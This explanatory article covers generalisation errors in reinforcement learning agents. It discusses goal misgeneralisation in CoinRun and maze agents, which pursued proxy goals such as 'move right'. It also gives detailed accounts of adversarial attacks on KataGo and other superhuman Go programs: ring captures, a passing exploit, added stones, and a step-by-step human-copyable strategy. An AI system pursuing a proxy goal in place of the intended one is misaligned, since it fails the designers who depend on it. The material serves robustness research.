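# Reducing generalisation errors in reinforcement learning agents with inductive biases, data augmentation and human expert data

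## What are generalisation errors, and what shapes how an agent generalises?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. No one tells it which action was right. Its training never covers every situation it will later meet, so in a new situation it has to rely on whatever rule it learned from the old ones.

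A generalisation error is a mistake an agent makes when a rule it learned, which fitted its training data well, gives the wrong answer in a situation unlike those data. Statisticians often use the same term for the average error on fresh data from the same source as the training data, but an agent can do very well by that measure and still fail badly somewhere unfamiliar. Even very strong systems make such mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) showed that the Go program KataGo, which plays far above the level of any human, lost nearly every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

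### The parts of an agent

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Software generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

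The situation (researchers usually say "state") is what the screen shows at a given moment, and an action is a move such as a jump or a step to the right. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. Many agents also learn a value estimate, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from a given situation onwards. This estimate should be close to 10 when the agent is one step from the coin with nothing in the way, and lower when the agent is in front of an enemy.

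The aim of training, in the notation of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to find the policy with the highest value, meaning the highest expected sum of rewards from the starting situation $s_0$:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

In the kind of agent that Langosco and colleagues used, a neural network computes both the policy and the value estimate. As the agent plays many levels, training makes an action more likely in similar situations if it led to a better result than the value estimate had predicted, and less likely if it led to a worse one. The procedure contains no reference to coins, so training has to connect the number the agent receives at a certain moment with something on the screen.

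### Why training data leave the rule open

In the training levels, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "move right" both earn full reward in every level. Because the two rules call for the same behaviour in these levels, more training on them cannot distinguish one rule from the other.

Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The agent could have learned to move right or to head for any tall, left-facing wall, since either strategy would have done perfectly in training. Further experiments favoured "move right". The agent's policy and value estimate had also learned different proxies for the coin.

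Machine learning researchers call the general condition underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper documents such predictors behaving very differently in deployment in medical imaging, language processing, genomics and other fields. Held-out data are examples that developers set aside during training and use afterwards as a test. This standard check cannot catch the problem because the examples come from the same source as the training data, so held-out CoinRun levels would also have their coins at the right-hand end.

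When several rules fit the training data, which one an agent learns is partly down to chance. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) ties the degree of underspecification to how much the outcome depends on arbitrary and random factors in training. But chance does not explain CoinRun, where the behaviour was consistent across training runs with different random seeds. Inductive bias pushed all the runs the same way. The term covers whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data.

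In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Neither the training data nor the position of the objects indicated whether colour or shape earned the reward. Leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, in 102 trials. It preferred colour to shape, although the reward had not specified either preference. Whether this is an error depends on what the designer wanted.

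This can happen even if the two rules do not agree perfectly in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about a mouse-in-a-maze problem and others like it. In the maze, the cheese usually lies in one corner, so the agent may learn "go to the corner" instead of "go to the cheese". Scores run from 0 to 1. A level is distinguishing if a policy that is ideal for the wrong goal can fall short of the best score on the right goal by more than some amount $C$. On all other levels, any policy that is ideal for the wrong goal is also ideal for the right one. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. Training is never perfect, so suppose it stops at a policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

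A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop with this policy, which can then fall short by more than $\beta C$ in deployment. Suppose distinguishing levels make up one in a thousand levels during training and one in two in deployment, with $C = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The agent then loses at most 0.001 on average in training and more than 0.4 in deployment.

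This shows only that training can end with the agent learning the wrong rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left inductive bias out of their model, and inductive bias determines how likely that outcome is in a given case. The maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues suggest that it can be quite likely. When they placed the cheese at random within a region near the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was fairly large.

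### What a developer can change

Architecture is how the neural network's units are connected. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small calculation at every point of an image or board, combining each point only with its near neighbours. This makes local patterns easier to learn than long-range ones. Regularisation is a penalty or constraint in training that discourages some solutions, often those with large weights (the network's adjustable numbers).

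Data augmentation adds altered or specially constructed examples to the training data. It can reduce the ambiguity directly, because an example on which two rules disagree favours one of them. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. But this approach requires knowing where the rules disagree, or having a procedure for finding such cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a procedure that searches for levels with high regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. In theory, a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on any mix of levels from the same space. In practice, their agents pursued the right goal more often than conventionally trained ones, though not always.

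The initialisation is the set of weights from which reinforcement learning starts. These can be random or come from earlier training on something else, and they affect which solutions training reaches. Human demonstrations are records of what people did in the same task. Imitation learning trains a policy to predict those actions. The resulting policy can be the agent's starting point or an anchor policy, which is a fixed policy that training or search penalises the agent for deviating from. The categories overlap, since starting from a network that imitates people is both a choice of initialisation and a use of human data.

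### Go, in brief

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move once they are on the board. Each player tries to surround more of the board than the other.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group. An empty point next to a group is a liberty. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. An empty space that a group encloses is an eye. Players may not normally put a stone where it would have no liberties. A group with two separate eyes is therefore permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Groups without two eyes often end up in a race to capture each other. The side with more liberties tends to win the race, so miscounting liberties can lose the game.

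A ladder in Go is a chase that zigzags across the board. The attacker reduces a group to one liberty, the defender extends to get two, and this repeats. The defender loses the whole group if the chase reaches the edge, but the group usually escapes if it runs into one of the defender's other stones. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide the fight, even though the local pattern looks the same with or without it.

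Two rules for counting liberties in Go resemble the pair of rules in CoinRun. David Wu, who created KataGo, described them in a comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The correct rule counts the distinct empty points next to a group. In the other, each stone adds its liberties to a running total and passes the total to its neighbours, except the one it came from. This second rule can be made to work on a group shaped like a line or a branching tree. On a group that forms a large ring, called a cyclic group, the total can keep circling and count the same liberties again, which makes the group look safer than it is.

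The faulty rule is simpler to compute because it needs no record of the stones already counted. Wu estimates that large rings which are not already safe for other reasons arise in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn the correct rule. He was more than 70% confident that the error broadly comes from combining a convolutional network with scarce data, but he offered this as a hypothesis, without direct evidence from inside the network. The role of the convolutional network now looks doubtful, because *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in a program that is not built on one.

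### The AlphaZero training loop

KataGo and the other leading open-source Go programs learn by variants of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game but no human games. Its network starts with random weights, takes a position $s$ as input, and outputs a probability for every move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a value estimate $v$ between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win).

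Before moving, the program runs a tree search to look ahead from the current position, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search follows one line of play after another, and at each step it favours moves that have high probability under the policy, that have led to good value estimates so far, and that it has seldom tried. Visits are the number of positions the program examines per move. The search then produces new move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, that give most weight to the moves with the most visits. These probabilities are usually better than the network's initial ones because the search has checked some of the consequences.

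The program plays both sides of a game in this way, which is self-play, and the rules then give a result $z$ of +1, 0 or −1. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared difference pulls the value estimate towards actual results. The term with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ pulls the policy towards what the search recommended, so the network gradually learns to choose, without search, moves that it previously needed search to find. The last term regularises the network by penalising large weights, with $c$ setting the strength of the penalty. The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. Silver and colleagues trained the network for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. In Go, it took the program eight hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

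An agent that learns a game from only its rules still has inductive biases. Silver and colleagues point out that convolutional networks suit Go because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and liberties depend on adjacent points. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, also used data augmentation, training on all eight rotations and reflections of each position. AlphaZero dropped this because chess and shogi lack the symmetry. KataGo instead adds inputs that its developer designed by hand, including a map of the stones that a ladder could capture, so the network does not have to learn to recognise ladders itself.

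Self-play also determines which positions the network trains on. Both players use the same network, so positions that neither steers towards stay rare in the data, even those that might matter against a different opponent. Search only partly protects against this, because it evaluates the positions at the end of each line with the same value estimate, which may be wrong.

### KL divergence

Copying the search requires some measure of how far one set of move probabilities lies from another. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two policies $p$ and $q$ in the same situation,

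$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more likely each action is under $p$ than under $q$, with each action weighted by its probability under $p$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The policy term in the AlphaZero formula equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\boldsymbol{\pi} \,\Vert\, \mathbf{p})$ plus an amount that does not depend on the network, so reducing one reduces the other.

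KL divergence depends on the order in which two policies are compared, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, while an agent plays each half the time, the divergence of the agent from the people is about 0.51 and that of the people from the agent is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. The divergence of the agent from the people rises steeply if the agent favours a move that people almost never play, and becomes infinite if the agent gives any probability to a move that has zero probability under the human policy. This makes it a natural penalty for keeping an agent near an anchor policy.

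### Human-like play and human robustness

An agent can behave like a person in two senses. Human-like play means choosing the moves that people choose, which researchers can measure by how often the agent's move matches a person's in the same position. Human robustness means avoiding every game-losing blunder that a person would avoid.

Tseng and colleagues define the second idea using a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and may, at any point, ask a person of ordinary skill to take over some decisions. The agent is human-robust against a given set of opponents if there is no point at which this person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. "Consistently" rules out lucky guesses. "Intentionally" rules out the right move made for a bad reason, as when a beginner wastes a turn capturing stones that were already lost and happens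 to remove a danger. The standard is not demanding for attacks on cyclic groups. The attacker keeps a small, weak group inside the ring, and a person only has to capture it before the ring is captured, which amateurs manage practically every time.

An agent can play like people and still lack robustness, because its match rate with human moves is an average over all positions. Suppose a policy predicts the human move in half of all positions, and large rings appear in one game in a thousand. If it got every move wrong in those games, its match rate would fall from 50% to about 49.95%, which no one would notice. Human records may not help much with such positions either, because they contain so few of them.

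Conversely, a perfectly robust player could have a poor match rate with human moves. A position often has several winning moves, and a player that never blundered could regularly choose ones that people overlook or dislike. An agent's play can also resemble human play without human data. During self-play in chess, AlphaZero independently discovered each of the twelve openings most popular among people and played them frequently, presumably because they are good openings.

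A Go program can get stronger through thousands of small improvements in ordinary positions without getting any better at handling a rare one. According to Scientific American, Wu describes the leading Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

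## Why did superhuman Go programs lose to amateurs?

Wang and colleagues found KataGo's worst cases by training another program, the adversary, to look for them. They chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. The adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any other player, but it had the advantage of practising against a single opponent that never changed.

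### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary by having it repeatedly play KataGo, the victim, whose weights were fixed. They call this victim-play, in contrast to self-play, where both sides keep learning. The adversary learned only from positions in which it was to move, because training on the victim's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo rather than beat it.

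The researchers also changed the tree search. A self-play program predicts its opponent's replies with its own policy, which is sensible when the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search took the replies from KataGo's network instead. The researchers therefore needed to be able to run that network on any position, but they did not need to see its weights. The version they mostly used drew replies directly from KataGo's policy, as if KataGo never looked ahead, because simulating its full search at every step would have taken far too much computation. The adversary's model of KataGo was therefore slightly wrong when KataGo did search.

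The adversary began with random weights, and it would have learned little from the results if it had lost every game to KataGo. It was trained with KataGo's own method, in which the network also predicts things such as which player will own each point at the end, so it could learn even from lost games. The researchers also raised the difficulty in steps. The adversary first played early, weak snapshots of KataGo that used no search, and it moved on to a later snapshot whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest snapshot, it faced versions with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

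Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor. KataGo's own training took an estimated 15,881 such days or more, so the adversary needed just under 14% as much computing. It played about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. A version saved partway through training, after using 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

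In principle, a more efficient training method might have produced a better Go player for the same money. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a loop in the results, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and weak humans beat the adversary. An adversary that was simply better at Go would not lose to weak humans.

### The passing trick

The first adversary trained against KataGo exploited a different flaw, using 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The adversary would secure one corner and leave some stones inside the much larger area that KataGo had surrounded. Two human players would agree that those stones were lost and remove them before counting. The computer rules used in these games count the board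 as it stands, so the leftover stones kept KataGo from scoring that territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won. After its last move, KataGo had estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that people do not normally score the game this way and that this adversary loses under realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had configured it to play by them, so its mistake was real, though easy to patch. Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the patched version, and it learned to win by capturing rings. Its wins do not depend on how the leftover stones are scored.

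### How often the ring attack wins

Wang and colleagues tested the new adversary against the strongest KataGo network of the time, with and without the patch. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
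| 1 million | unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and overtakes the best humans at around 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each. The true win rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be somewhat below 60% or above 80%, and either would be remarkable for a program that examines 600 positions a move.

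Deeper search prevents some of KataGo's mistakes, but not all of them. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost, each the last moment at which it could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. The adversary in those games had trained against little search. After it trained against deeper search, its traps took longer to play out, and KataGo's fatal mistake came an average of about 8.4 moves before the capture, up from 6.4. Pelrine then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five, because even a search that deep relies on the same faulty value estimate.

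### What a game looks like

*Game analysis*, a page on the paper's website, follows one game against the patched KataGo at 1,600 visits. The adversary plays poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo's estimate of its winning chances is above 90%. At move 20, the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead by any normal judgement, and KataGo surrounds it. From move 74 onwards, the adversary slowly encircles KataGo's surrounding stones, which by now form a ring. This takes more than a hundred moves, and KataGo could save the ring at almost any point. Someone who had played Go for a few months might find the saving move. At move 189 the adversary closes the last way out, and the ring is lost.

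According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's estimate of its winning chance typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. In another game on the same page, with 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% at move 248 and below 1% two moves later. It was back above 99% at move 254, fell and rose again, then dropped below 1% for good at move 272, one move before the ring was captured.

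KataGo loses partly because, with its supposed lead, it ignores moves near the ring and plays elsewhere, as a strong player reasonably would if the ring were safe. A very early and much weaker snapshot of KataGo was harder to trap this way. During training, the adversary's results against that snapshot got worse while its results against stronger ones improved. Pelrine suspected that the early snapshot also failed to detect the danger, but made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

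### A weak player with a strategy people can copy

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, won both his games against the ring adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the same site's *Human games* page. The team also put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ended with a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level. In these games its search still modelled the human opponent as KataGo, which must have hurt its play somewhat. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have changed much, since the adversary did not even transfer well between different snapshots of KataGo.

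A person can learn the adversary's strategy. Pelrine studied its game records and then played without any help from a computer. The forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* describes his method step by step. The player makes a small group inside the program's territory, with barely enough room to live, and lets the program surround it with a ring of stones. Meanwhile, the player loosely surrounds that ring so that it cannot connect to anything else. Then the player fills the ring's liberties one by one. The post advises continuing even though the liberty count may make the race look hopeless, because the program will usually play somewhere else.

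Pelrine beat KataGo and the open-source program Leela Zero when each program had 100,000 visits per move, a setting where even top professionals normally lose. He also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He even beat that program after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

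"Amateurs" therefore refers to both the novices who beat the adversary and the 6-dan amateur who beat KataGo. The post compares his level to that of an international master in chess, but even he would not have been expected to win those games by ordinary play. Other players have since repeated the attack on several programs.

### Is it only KataGo?

Wang and colleagues ran the adversary, unchanged, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Both rates are far below 97%, but a novice-level player should win none of these games. In a comment on the forum post, a team member calculated that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would rank among the top 250 professionals.

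The adversary's search also assumed that its opponent was KataGo, so it kept mispredicting these programs' moves. David Wu, KataGo's developer, avoided this problem by setting up ring positions by hand and checking how three independent programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, evaluated them. All three misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo did. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's plain-language account of its work, reports the same flaw in the Chinese program Fine Art. The programs apparently share the misjudgement, and the low win rates mostly reflect how hard it was for this adversary to steer an unfamiliar opponent into a ring.

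### Meaningless stones

Lan and colleagues looked for a different kind of mistake, without training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two "meaningless" stones, usually deep inside territory that clearly belonged to one side. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the winning chances no more than passing would, according to a KataGo search of 800 visits. They searched for successful attacks automatically. An attack succeeded if the program under test judged the original position correctly but badly misjudged the altered one.

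They tested the attack against KataGo, at 50 visits per move, on positions from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. In 58% of the games they found a position where the extra stones badly distorted KataGo's value estimate, and in 68% they found one where the stones led it to play a clearly losing move. In one example, KataGo saved four unimportant stones instead of capturing a large white group. More search made the attack harder. Adding a single stone produced a bad move in 79% of games at 25 visits and 21% at 50.

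Three amateur players checked a random sample of 100 cases and could quickly confirm that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They recognised all of the network's bad moves as bad when it had played without search, but only 70% when it had used search, because looking ahead removes the crudest errors.

We can learn less about real games from these failures than from the ring attack. No one had to steer KataGo into the positions, and Lan and colleagues had no systematic way to do so. Wang and colleagues add that the altered positions are unrealistic because KataGo's input includes the most recent moves, which now appear to show KataGo playing a pointless one.

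Lan and colleagues found that KataGo's network relied too heavily on the last move, which may help explain why the one-stone attack worked. When they averaged the network's policy over two different orderings of the recent moves, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 58%. This weakness is unrelated to the one involving rings, so KataGo had at least two separate weaknesses that an amateur could recognise. Wang and colleagues showed another with a hand-built position that Black can always win by connecting a row of groups whenever White threatens to separate them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time.

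### How a network could miscount a ring

Wu's explanation of the ring attack starts from how information moves through a convolutional network. Since each layer combines a point only with its near neighbours, news from further away has to travel one step per layer, and Wu compares the process to a game of telephone. (KataGo also has some parts that summarise the whole board, which this sketch leaves out.)

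Suppose part of the network counts a group's liberties by passing counts between neighbouring stones. A stone with one liberty of its own receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and one from its western neighbour. It adds its own liberty to each count before passing it on, so it sends four west and two east. It can also add three, one and one to get five, the correct total for the group. If the group branches, the stone at the fork adds up the counts from each branch. No stone sends a neighbour's own count back to it, so on a line or a tree each liberty is counted once.

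On a ring the count comes back anyway, from the other side. A small example with messages going in one direction shows the effect. Take a chain of 12 stones with three liberties in all, and credit each liberty to a single stone. Write $\ell_i$ for the liberties credited to stone $i$, and $m_i^{(t)}$ for the count that stone $i$ reports after $t$ layers. All counts start at zero, and in every layer each stone adds its own liberties to whatever its neighbour last reported:

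$$m_i^{(t)} = \ell_i + m_{i-1}^{(t-1)}$$

In an open chain, stone 1 has no neighbour before it, so its count is always $\ell_1$. The last stone, number 12, reaches the full count of 3 within 12 layers. Further layers change nothing, so its count is still 3 after 24 layers.

Joining the ends, so that stone 12 passes messages to stone 1, forms a ring. After 12 layers, each stone's count includes every liberty once and is 3, which is correct. But the messages keep going round, so the count reaches 6 by layer 24 and would reach 9 by layer 36. The network could avoid this by stopping after one lap, but when to stop depends on the size of the ring, and the number of layers is fixed.

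An error of that size can decide a capturing race. A group with three liberties loses to one with five, but if the network counts the three as six, it will predict a win and defending will appear unnecessary.

The small numbers are only for illustration. Wu's paper on KataGo, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), lists markers for stones with one, two or three liberties among the network's inputs, so the network does not have to count those liberties itself. But the markers can come too late. In one of Pelrine's games, the ring could no longer be saved about 40 moves before he captured it, when it still had several liberties.

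To count rings correctly, the network would have to record with each message where its liberties came from, which would use more of its capacity. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such shapes appear in every game. Wu estimates that large, unsafe rings occur in under 0.1% of games. He adds that in top professional play, a notable one appears only every few years and tends to be reported in Go news.

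### How good is the evidence?

Wu's main evidence is that breaking the ring removes the misjudgement. He edited many of the positions that KataGo got wrong so that the surrounding stones no longer connected in a ring, while the group inside stayed surrounded. KataGo then judged them correctly. Whether most of the liberties lay inside or outside the ring also made no difference. The forum poster had doubted the theory because KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties on the inside. Wu thought this supported his theory, since it suggests that KataGo handles inside liberties well until a large ring appears.

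Wang and colleagues made the same comparison with tighter controls. They built pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. One position in each pair had a complete ring and the other a broken one, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same in both. Many snapshots of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

They also found that in layer 26 of the network, two or three of the 256 channels (separate maps of the board that each layer computes) changed across the whole board when the ring broke. Those channels did not react to a similar change in a position where the ring was already broken.

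This is strong evidence that KataGo's mistake depends on the ring, but it does not show that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. No one has identified a channel that holds a running count, and Wang and colleagues warn that the channels they found may be responding to an error made earlier in the network.

The adversary's training history complicates the theory a little. About 40% of the way through training, it was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search. It did this by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, and most of those groups were not rings, so the network's judgement of liberties was evidently unreliable in other positions too. However, this early attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, while the later ring attack did.

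Wu was more than 70% confident about the broad cause only, and said the details might be wrong. When someone asked whether a different architecture would do better, he said he had no idea. The result from Tseng and colleagues is evidence against the convolutional part of his explanation, but doesn't affect the part about the scarcity of rings.

### Two notions of a liberty

People who wrote about the attack disagreed over what it means for the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the version they debated, any capable learner who studies a subject ends up with certain concepts. Liberties in Go look like an ideal test because the game has few basic concepts, all exactly defined, and KataGo had played tens of millions of games. The forum post's author had been certain that such a program would learn these concepts properly, and took the result as a point against the hypothesis. One commenter called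 it a big strike because the network had instead learned a very similar concept that matched the real one almost everywhere in normal play.

Wu replied that both ways of counting liberties are simple concepts. The number of distinct empty points is more elegant to a mathematician, because it is the size of a set, but the running total is the simpler procedure. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a set of connected places and forget to mark the ones they have visited. The code is shorter and works until the connections form a loop. Because so few games distinguish the two concepts, a slight difference in how easy they are to learn could determine which one the neural network learns.

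On this account, "natural" has no meaning until someone specifies what the learner finds easy. Some commenters drew a milder conclusion, one of them holding that the world may still have real divisions but that a learner finds them only if its designers build it to. Others thought this was too generous to the hypothesis, because KataGo had trained only to win and the human concept is plainly the right one for winning, yet it still learned something else. Most concepts that people care about have no such clear measure of success.

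Wu's tests of other programs both support and weaken this argument. Four independently trained programs converged, as the hypothesis predicts, but on the same mistake. They had also all learned by much the same method, so their agreement is little evidence of what a very different learner would do. The whole argument also assumes that the programs miscount liberties, which remains a hypothesis.

According to the forum post, much depended on whether KataGo had one or two bugs that extra training could fix, or endlessly many. KataGo's developer has since added ring positions to its training, but Tseng and colleagues still trained a ring attack that beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

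## Does a different network architecture remove the error?

David Wu attributed the ring error partly to convolution. If he was right, a network that moves information around the board differently should judge rings better after similar training. Two groups have tested this in Go. One removed convolution from the body of the network, and the program still lost to ring attacks. The other mixed convolution with a different kind of layer, and the program lost much less often, though in an easier test.

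### How information crosses the board

A convolutional layer in a Go program typically combines each point with the eight around it, so information needs 18 layers to travel from one corner of a 19 by 19 board to the opposite corner. According to *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a forum post that examines Leela Zero's network, information about a point stays at that point while successive layers refine it.

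Large networks have enough layers for every point on the board to receive information, in principle, from every other point. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks, each with two convolutional layers. But a rule about a long chain of stones is still hard to learn, because many layers have to pass on the same information without distorting it.

Convolution can also help a network generalise, because it uses the same weights everywhere on the board. A post in the forum thread *Large board go (21x21 and up)* reports that KataGo networks seemed to play reasonably well on boards up to 29 by 29, although they had trained on nothing larger than 19 by 19.

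A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has no built-in idea of a neighbour. It treats the board as a list of tokens, each of which stands for one point or a small square of points. For each token $i$, a layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of them lists of numbers. (This value has nothing to do with the agent's value estimate.) The layer compares the token's query with the key of every token on the board and turns the results into weights:

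$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. The output $y_i$ is a weighted average of the values of all the tokens, with the largest weights on the tokens whose keys best match the query. This operation, called self-attention, lets the output at any point depend on any other point in a single layer, however far apart they are.

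However, a transformer has to learn from data that adjacent points usually matter most, using only information about each token's position. It is also slower, since 361 points make about 130,000 pairs to compare in every layer.

Self-attention doesn't count liberties correctly by itself, either. To count them, the network has to attend from a stone to the empty points next to its group, so it must first trace the connections between stones to find which ones belong to that group. A transformer can trace these connections in longer steps than a convolutional network, but it can also learn a shortcut that works on ordinary groups.

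### A transformer trained by self-play

Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and most of its training method, but replaced its convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a type of network designed for images. Each token covered a two-by-two square of points. They first trained a 4-layer network by having it play itself. An 8-layer network then trained on those games before continuing with its own self-play, and a 16-layer network did the same. The whole process took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor. The transformers played all the training games, so the final network could not have picked up the error by copying a convolutional program.

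The researchers estimated the program's strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games. Its estimated rating was 3863 at 32,768 visits per move and 3974 at 65,536 visits. The highest human rating on record is 3877. The program also reached ninth place on a public Go server and won two of three games against professionals. But the December 2023 version of KataGo reached an estimated 3951 with only 64 visits, so the transformer was a much weaker network that needed far more search to reach a similar rating.

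For comparison, the researchers trained a 10-block convolutional network with similar settings. It was slightly stronger than the 8-layer transformer, which had five times as many weights. Convolution evidently suited Go better, at least with this design and amount of training.

They then ran the original ring adversary against the 16-layer transformer without further training. The adversary won 2.5% of games when the transformer had 512 visits per move. As with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the rate was low but should have been zero. The result surprised Tseng and colleagues, who had thought an architecture with different biases might fail in different ways.

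They then retrained the adversary against the transformer for another 409 processor-days, about a fifth of the processor time used to train the original adversary. It won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, although it had trained against at most 2,048. The retrained adversary tended to build small groups inside the ring and to fill most of the board with stones.

*Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes one of these games. The adversary began marking out the centre at move 17, and the transformer surrounded the adversary's group there, closing the ring at move 248. At move 255 the transformer captured the group inside, which would normally have ended the danger, but the adversary built another group in the empty space. By move 283 the ring could not be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Kellin Pelrine also used a ring attack to beat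 the transformer at 65,536 visits.

The retrained adversary also did very well against the convolutional comparison network, so it was not only exploiting a quirk of transformers. Both networks developed the weakness early in training, and it showed no sign of fading. They became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger at ordinary Go. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which the researchers take as a hint that transformers may be slightly more robust.

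### What the transformer result rules out

A network without convolution can also make this mistake, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause. They attribute the shared weakness either to AlphaZero-style training or to deep learning more generally. They think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays itself may explore too little.

The experiment does not rule out convolution as a contributor to the error. A convolutional network and a transformer could learn a wrong rule for different reasons, and convolution could still make that rule more likely to be learned. However, the original adversary won a few games without retraining, which suggests that the two kinds of network misjudge similar positions and makes separate causes less likely.

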